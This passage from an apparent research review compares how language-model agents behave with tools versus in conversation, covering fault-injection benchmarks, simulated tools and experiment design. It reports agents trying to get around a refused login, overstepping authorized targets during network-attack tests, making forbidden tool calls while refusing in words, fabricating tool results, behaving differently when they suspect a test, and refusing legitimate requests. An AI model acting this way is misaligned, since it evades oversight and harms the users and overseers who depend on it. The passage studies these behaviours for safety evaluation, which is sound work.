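To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues reset it to its value for the matching chat request. This reversed 13% of Llama's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 24% of Qwen's and 34% of Command R's. It reversed 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made unsafe calls on only 13% of the prompts. In most of the reversed cases, the model made no tool call rather than a safer one. The signal therefore affects whether a model acts, but it explains only part of the gap.

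The signal also probably does not always represent refusal. Removing it from chat made Mistral, Command R and Llama refuse less, as expected, but Qwen's refusal rate rose from 78% to 94% and Gemma's from 66% to 100%. Gupta and colleagues built the signal by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it may partly track whether a request is harmful rather than whether the model will refuse it.

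Rodríguez and colleagues studied this difference in eight models. A direction learned from conversation still separated harmful requests from harmless ones when the models had tools, which suggests that the models still detected the harm. But at the same measured level of harm, they refused less often with tools than in conversation. The gap was largest, at 43 to 98 percentage points, for the third of requests that the models represented as least harmful.

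Adding tools also shifted the models' internal vectors, but no more along the harm direction than along random ones. A weaker harm signal is therefore not enough to show that tools suppress refusal in particular. The more convincing finding is that a request has to look more harmful before models with tools decline to act on it.

### Deciding whether to call a tool at all

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied how models behave before a tool returns any result. They gave seven small open models a tool that fetches a web page, and paired each of 296 harmful requests with the address of a relevant page. For comparison, they asked the same models to summarize the same pages.

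The models called the tool for 95% to 100% of the summaries but for only 8% to 90% of the harmful requests, so most of them became more cautious before acting. The requested operation affected the decision more than the topic did. Replacing the operation with a neutral one changed the calling rate by 19 points on average, while replacing the topic changed it by 8.

A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the harmful calls. This is less alarming than it sounds, since fetching a page changes nothing and an agent could reasonably read a page before deciding how to respond. Nawal and colleagues therefore also judged the final answers, and counted harm whether or not the model had called the tool:

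P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call).

The second term matters most for Mistral-7B, which called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests and looks by far the most cautious by that measure. But it gave harmful answers in every run with a call and in 64.5% of those without one, so its total rate of harmful answers is 0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645, or about 67%. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool for 70% of the requests, yet its total was only 42%, because it never gave a harmful answer without the tool. Mistral was more cautious about using the tool than about what it wrote, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

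Caution learned in conversation can also carry over to tools. Nawal and colleagues trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, with no tool calls in the training data. Harmful calls then fell by 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo, while all three still called the tool for at least 95% of the summaries. The other four models either lost some or all of their ability to use the tool for harmless requests or produced malformed calls. This is a pilot result, with one training run per model, but it is evidence against the view that words and actions are entirely separate.

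### When caution holds or increases

Results on ordinary tasks are also mixed. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two open models to make transfers in a simulated bank that allowed at most $1,000 at a time. On plain requests, Llama 3.1 70B broke or tried to break the rules in 63% of runs with tools, while Mistral 7B never did. When requests described an emergency, Mistral broke the rules in 18% of runs with tools and gave advice that went against them in 18% of runs without tools. Mistral's low rates on these requests were exceptions, since violations with tools across all types of request reached 85% for Llama and 76% for Mistral.

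Developers now test agents' actions directly. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested models in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorized payments or leaked data. Every task could be completed safely.

| Unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
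| With a policy on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the older model's rate but made little difference to the newer one, which already did well without it. OpenAI also tested what models do when they hit a barrier such as a refused login. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. These results show that caution with tools can improve quickly, but they include no comparison with caution in conversation.

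An agent's caution with tools can change separately from its caution in conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful chat requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models, but refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as they did. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

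### Simulated tools and real ones

The academic studies of forbidden actions used simulated tools or recorded calls without running them. A model that recognizes a database as fake may call the tool freely because no one can be hurt, or it may behave better than usual because it suspects a test. The measured gap could therefore be too large or too small, and none of these experiments compared real tools with simulated ones. OpenAI lists models' awareness of being tested as a limitation of its own results.

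Agents can also treat real systems as part of an exercise. OpenAI describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents had to break into simulated company networks. The institute authorized attacks only on those networks but left live internet access on so that the agents could download tools. OpenAI counts 19 events from this test, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In a fully simulated environment, an agent that oversteps its authorization can't reach a real system, so testers have to infer the harm it might have done from the calls it attempted.

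## Can a robustness test of prompt-only agents predict how agents with tools behave?

Huang and colleagues tested teams that mostly just exchanged text and found that one faulty member lowered performance by 5.5 to 23.7 points on average, depending on the team's structure. A developer who gives such a team a code interpreter and a customer database may or may not see a similar loss. No published experiment has measured the same team with and without such tools, so a forecast depends on assumptions about what changes when agents can act.

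### Five things that would have to stay the same

We can write a team's expected loss as a sum over the kinds of fault it meets:

loss = Σ *r* × *s* × (1 − *d* × *u*) × *h*

For each kind of fault, *r* is how often it occurs, *s* the chance that it reaches an agent that builds on it, *d* the chance that the team detects it, *u* the chance that the team can still undo a detected error, and *h* the harm done by an error that remains. Anyone who carries a result over from prompt-only agents to agents with tools assumes that none of these changes much and that the test's score is a fair measure of *h*.

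A prompt-only test can underestimate how often a fault spoils runs once agents have tools, as these invented numbers show. Suppose a false message enters 10% of a prompt-only team's runs and always reaches an agent that builds on it. The team detects the message 60% of the time and can always correct the text when it does, so the fault spoils 0.10 × (1 − 0.6 × 1) = 4% of runs. With an interpreter, the team detects 80% of false messages but can't correct the fault in half of those cases, because it has already sent an email or changed a record. The fault then spoils 0.10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 6% of runs.

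If the tool also returns a wrong result in 5% of runs, and the team detects a fifth of these errors but only half of those in time, this adds 0.05 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 4.5 percentage points to the team's losses. Its losses have then risen from 4% to 10.5%, even though it has become better at detecting false messages.

### Which faults occur, and who sees them

Agents with tools still send each other messages, so all the faults Huang and colleagues introduced could also occur in a team with tools. But those faults were all in messages and role prompts. None resembled a truncated table or a false report of success, so the test provides no value of *r* or *d* for faults of that kind.

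A shared file also changes which agents see a fault. Huang and colleagues describe each team structure as a graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first reports to the second. In a linear team, each agent in the middle has one arrow in and one arrow out. A shared file adds connections that this graph leaves out, because an agent that reads the file receives work from every agent that has edited it. A "linear" team whose members all work in one code repository is therefore not linear in the sense the experiment tested. More agents may read a mistake, and more may be able to correct it.

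### Agents with tools choose what they look at

When a test alters messages, the experimenters largely decide what evidence the recipient has. The recipient can ask its teammates for more, but that may not help. In Huang and colleagues' Camel team, problems that the agents failed to solve took an average of 11.6 rounds of conversation with injected errors, compared with 9.8 without them.

An agent with tools can look for evidence outside the conversation, but it may look too late or not at all. SSCBench (He et al., October 2026) measures this in simulated airline and retail tasks. It tests five models on four kinds of false tool result, with 1,191 faulted runs in total. The main analysis uses only the first run of each case with each model.

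| What the tool result gets wrong | Where the contrary evidence is | Runs that relied on the false result |
|---|---|---|
| The date of a return flight, moved earlier | the outbound flight, in the same result | 149 of 149 |
| The type of payment | the payment's identifier, in the same result | 89 of 150 |
| The option chosen for an ordered product | the product's own record | 47 of 58 |
| Whether a reservation was changed | the reservation, if the agent reads it again | 101 of 141 |

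A run counted as relying on the false result if the agent treated that result as true in a message, a tool call or a handoff. Checking the value by looking it up did not count.

He and colleagues included a case only if they could show that an agent could find the contrary evidence through ordinary tool calls before it first needed the fact. They also tested a model on a case only if it had solved the same task without the fault. An agent that failed had therefore shown it could do the task, and it could have discovered the error.

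In the return-date case, every run relied on the wrong date, even though the same tool result contained information that contradicted it. Giving agents evidence of an error therefore does not guarantee that they will detect it.

### The flight that never changed

The false report of a changed flight, from the introduction to fault injection, shows why timing matters. Let *T*ₑ be the step at which the agent has seen enough evidence to contradict the report, and *T*ₛ the step at which it first uses the supposed change, for instance by telling the customer. The evidence arrives before use if *T*ₑ < *T*ₛ and after use if *T*ₛ < *T*ₑ. If the agent never reads the reservation again, the evidence never arrives.

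| Model | Evidence before use | After use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| All runs | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs that relied on the false report | 17 | 27 | 57 |

In 101 of the 141 runs (72%), the agent relied on the false report. In 84 of these, it had not yet seen any contrary evidence. In the other 17, it had seen the unchanged reservation and still treated the flight as changed. A prompt to check the record might help in the 84 runs, but not in the 17.

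The models also differed in which of these mistakes they made. DeepSeek-V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra relied on the false report every time. DeepSeek-V4 Pro never checked the reservation again, while Terra usually checked it only after telling the customer. Luna and DeepSeek Flash usually checked in time. Luna relied on the report in only one of 29 runs, but Flash accounts for at least 13 of the 17 runs in which a model disregarded the evidence.

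Every run without timely evidence relied on the report, but this is partly due to the fault's design, since an agent that confirms the change before checking has already relied on the report. He and colleagues also warn that these comparisons are descriptive, because a model that checks early may be more careful in other ways.

Two further experiments come closer to showing a cause. In the first, He and colleagues removed an interface cue that prompted the agent to reread the reservation. Across 115 matched runs, the agent reread it in 18, down from 61, and had timely evidence in none, down from 54. It relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76. In the second, they changed what the reservation record showed so that it agreed with the false report. Reliance rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56, so the agent had avoided relying on the report in the other nine because the record contradicted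 it, rather than out of general caution.

So a small change to a tool's interface can raise a failure rate from 66% to 100%, and this effect can't be detected in a test without tools. Even with the interface fixed, the results weren't entirely stable. When He and colleagues repeated the same case with the same model, 11 of 89 groups of repeats fell into more than one timing category.

### Withdrawing a statement and undoing an action

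By the end of the run, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late no longer claimed that the flight had changed. Of the 17 that had seen it in time and disregarded it, 14 still made the claim.

Correcting an error doesn't necessarily undo the damage. He et al. distinguish between preventing an error, revising what the agent says about it, and repairing its effects. For example, a customer wrongly told that a flight has changed may have canceled a hotel booking before the correction arrives.

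The programming tests Huang and colleagues used have no equivalent of the canceled hotel. A bad draft doesn't affect the result if the final program passes, so *u* is effectively 1 for any error the team finds before it submits. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversible actions first among the differences between agents and chatbots.

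### Replaying a run with one tool result changed

Real tools may return different results from one day to the next, which makes it hard to tell what a fault changed. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) deals with this using a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The program first runs the agent normally and saves every tool result. It then runs the agent again on the same task, answers matching calls from the saved results, and changes exactly one of them to introduce a fault. A developer can add a safeguard and run the agent a third time against the same fault.

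Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. On average, the agents passed 92% of the scenarios with timeouts, refusals and similar faults, and the same share of those with malicious content in a tool's output or description. They passed only 47.5% when the tool returned outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without reporting an error. When asked for India's current population, three of the five gave a figure from the 2011 census as current, although the tool's result included the year. This is the same weakness as the silent ingestion described earlier.

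Some of the safeguards worked well. With Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the number of timeout scenarios passed from three to all ten. However, the number of outdated-data scenarios passed fell from four to three.

Retries also raised the number of refused-access scenarios passed from three to ten, presumably because AgentCheck had altered only the first response and the second call received the real one, whereas an agent that really lacks permission will be refused again. Small changes in these scores may also be due to chance. Llama passed 77 scenarios in the main comparison but 72 in the safeguard experiment before any safeguard was added, and one fault type differed by three scenarios out of ten.

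The method controls what a tool returns but not which calls the agent makes. Once the agent makes a call it didn't make in the first run, that call goes to the live tool and the comparison is no longer exact. Mazumder and Lia recommend using the method only with tools that can't change anything or with isolated copies, since the first run carries out real calls. They also note that a successful safeguard test covers only the fault and scenario tested.

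### When the score misses the harm

A score based on an agent's final text can miss most of the effect of a fault. Gurram also applied a simple text-matching score to the runs from the experiment where one wrong argument raised the error rate by 22 points. By that score, the error rate fell by 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city still contained words from the reference answer.

The choice of score can also change a ranking. Gurram ranked seven models by text matching and then by a program that checked their tool calls and answers. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

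Automatic analysis of the full record can also miss failures. He and colleagues tested several programs for finding where an agent first relied on a false result. The most accurate found the exact step in 51% of the runs that relied on one. It recognized reliance in 93% of the runs where contrary evidence appeared in time, but in only 9% of those where it never appeared. An evaluator using it would miss nearly all the cases in which the agent never checked. A grader that reads only messages can similarly miss agents that refuse in words while making the forbidden tool call.

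Li and colleagues found little reason to expect a model's rank on one safety test to match its rank on another. They ran 12 models on four tests for agents, and the four rankings had a Kendall's *W* of 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The tests covered different risks, including harmful requests and instructions hidden in a tool's output, so some disagreement is natural. But it would be unwise to choose a model for one of these risks based on its rank on a test of another.

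### Do simulated tools predict behavior with real ones?

Testers often use simulated tools because an agent can't do any damage with them. Anyone who uses these tests to forecast how agents will behave also has to extrapolate from simulated tools to real ones.

Gurram made the most direct comparison, giving four OpenAI models the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real web search, a Python interpreter, a calculator and file reading. The models called tools equally often in both conditions, and fabricated a result in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. The difference (real minus simulated) was −2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.6 to 1.2, within the 10-point margin Gurram had set in advance. GPT-4.1 was an exception, fabricating results 8.8 points less often with real tools.

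That is encouraging, but these tools did little more than look things up and calculate, and Gurram didn't inject any faults. We can infer little from it about how an agent that can delete files or charge a customer's card would behave.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had the model write the next reply, and based the forecasts on the results. The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

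Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect the software that generated the replies, which they have since changed, but they regard realistic tools as the harder problem.

They then built a better tool simulator for coding agents and asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. With the basic simulator, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original run, the matching code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to live services, that rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. With these aids, GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real runs.

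Few outside researchers have such records. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with 50 real records from Lark, a workplace application. Simulators written from the documentation alone returned generic error messages instead of Lark's specific error codes. This is a serious defect in a fault test because the agent's response depends on the content of the error message.

Models can often tell a simulation from real use, and making the simulation more realistic can change what they do. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied safety tests in which one model plays the user and the tools for another. They showed the tested model a simulated record and a real one, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the simulated one 10% of the time, and Opus 4.8 did so 2% of the time.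 When the simulating model revised each of its actions several times, these figures rose to 26% and 7%.

Concerning behavior then rose in three of the four models and fell in GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, but it stopped doing so in the more realistic scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. The revisions changed more about the scenarios than their realism, so we can't attribute these shifts to realism alone. But the results suggest that no single correction factor would turn a simulation score into a forecast of behavior in real use.

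A simulator can also introduce unintended faults. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a test database that ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that misspelled a field in a filter received all the records instead of the filtered ones. Another flaw made some records unreachable, which hid the behavior the experiment was meant to measure. The researchers threw out 51 pilot runs and wrote 15 checks for the corrected tools.

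Even a faithful simulator may leave out the consequences of an action. The customer-service tests in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) used made-up responses for any tool that changes something. They caught failed tool calls before release but did not test delays, lasting changes or side effects, which determine whether a team can undo an error.

### What could carry over

The ranking of team structures is more likely to carry over to agents with tools than the size of their losses is. Huang and colleagues found that hierarchical teams lost the least and linear teams the most with both models and both ways of introducing errors. But the linear teams' loss ranged from 17 to 37 points across those four comparisons, and the hierarchical teams' from 4 to 7. If the size of a loss can double when only the model and the way of introducing errors change, we shouldn't expect it to stay the same when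 agents have tools.

Even the order is less certain than four matching results suggest, because all four came from the same six systems. The order probably arose because a second version of the work escaped the fault, and that explanation is more useful than the labels. When agents have tools, the two versions also need separate sources, because two debaters who query the same outdated database will agree on the same wrong answer, however well the judge compares them.

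| Finding from teams that mostly talk | What to expect with tools |
|---|---|
| A second version of the work protects the team | Should hold if the versions use different data sources |
| Faulty instructions do more harm than faulty work | Plausible, since tools don't correct a wrong goal |
| Errors that leave a program running do more harm than those that stop it | Should hold more strongly with an interpreter |
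| A reassuring comment can hide a bug | Should weaken if the agent runs a good test |
| Telling agents to check one another restores most of the loss | Doubtful for false tool results, which the checker may trust |
| A team loses a given number of points | Should not carry over |

These are predictions from how the faults work, and an experiment could prove any of them wrong.

### An experiment that would answer the question

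The experiment would use one team, say an analyst, a coder and a tester, and keep the model, roles, documents and order of work the same. It would test four versions of the team, varying whether the agents can run code and whether their documents go directly to named agents or into a shared message pool.

Each team would first work without a fault. The experimenters would then alter the coder's program after the coder has finished with it, either in the message or in the pool entry, so that only a later check can catch the change. They would remove a colon in one version and make a loop stop one item early in the other. An interpreter would report an error only for the missing colon.

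The teams with an interpreter would also face two faults in the tool's result. The loud one is a timeout, and the silent one is a report that all tests passed when one had failed. This makes 16 conditions, three for each team without an interpreter and five for each team with one.

All the teams should have the same number of chances to revise their work. Another control would be a dummy interpreter that uses up a turn but returns nothing informative. This would help show how much of any improvement comes from the interpreter's output rather than from an extra attempt. The task should also include a step that the team can't undo, such as sending a message to a test customer.

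Let *S*₀ be the score without an interpreter and *S*₁ the score with one. The interpreter's effect on resilience is the drop without it minus the drop with it:

effect = [*S*₀(no fault) − *S*₀(fault)] − [*S*₁(no fault) − *S*₁(fault)]

A positive number means that the interpreter made the team more resilient. All the scores in this table are invented.

| Team | No fault | Missing colon | Loop stops early |
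|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages, no interpreter | 70% | 52% | 45% |
| Direct messages, interpreter | 80% | 78% | 57% |
| Pool, no interpreter | 72% | 60% | 42% |
| Pool, interpreter | 81% | 79% | 61% |

With direct messages, the effect is (70 − 52) − (80 − 78) = 16 points for the missing colon and (70 − 45) − (80 − 57) = 2 points for the loop. A researcher who tested only missing colons would conclude that interpreters make teams much more resilient, and one who tested only the loop would conclude that they hardly matter.

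With a pool, the effect for the loop is (72 − 42) − (81 − 61) = 10 points. In this invented example, the interpreter helps more when the tester can also read the original request and work out what the program should return.

Robustness tests should report scores alongside the effect on resilience. With direct messages and the faulty loop, the interpreter reduces the drop by only 2 points, but the team solves 57% of the problems instead of 45% because the interpreter also raises its score when there is no fault.

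Faults in the tool's result need a separate calculation, because a team without an interpreter has no equivalent fault. Suppose a false "all tests passed" lowers the score of the team with direct messages from 80% to 50%, and the faulty loop occurs in 10% of runs. Without the interpreter, the team averages 70 − 0.1 × 25 = 67.5%. With it, the team averages 80 − 0.1 × 23 = 77.7%, minus 30 points times the share of runs with a false report. If the two faults never coincide, the interpreter raises the average score as long as false reports occur in fewer than (77.7 − 67.5) / 30 = 34% of runs. Like the earlier break-even formula, this calculation treats all errors as equally harmful.

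The experiment would have to be large. The effect combines four proportions, so with *n* independent runs in each condition its standard error is at most

√(4 × 0.25 / *n*) = 1 / √*n*.

With the 164 problems of HumanEval, the standard error is 7.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 15 points either way. A test of that size would barely detect the largest of the invented effects. An interval of 5 points either way needs about 1,500 runs per condition, or roughly 25,000 in total. Giving every team the same problems and replaying recorded runs, as AgentCheck does, should reduce the number of runs needed.

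### What a report should state

A smaller study can still be useful to someone with a different team if its report includes the following:

- **Tools:** which tools each agent had, how often it used them, and whether any program ran code on the agents' behalf.
- **Fault:** where the fault entered, which agents could see it, and whether it went away when an agent tried again.
- **Scores:** the fault-free score next to every drop, with the number of runs and the uncertainty.
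- **Evidence:** how many runs met contrary evidence before first use, after it, or never, with the failure rate for each group.
- **Recovery:** whether the agents prevented the error, withdrew it, or repaired its effects in the environment.
- **Grading:** what the grader could see, and how often it was wrong in each condition.
- **Realism:** whether the tools were real, and if not, how the researchers compared them with real ones.
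- **Interface:** the exact instructions and tool messages, including any cue to check a result.
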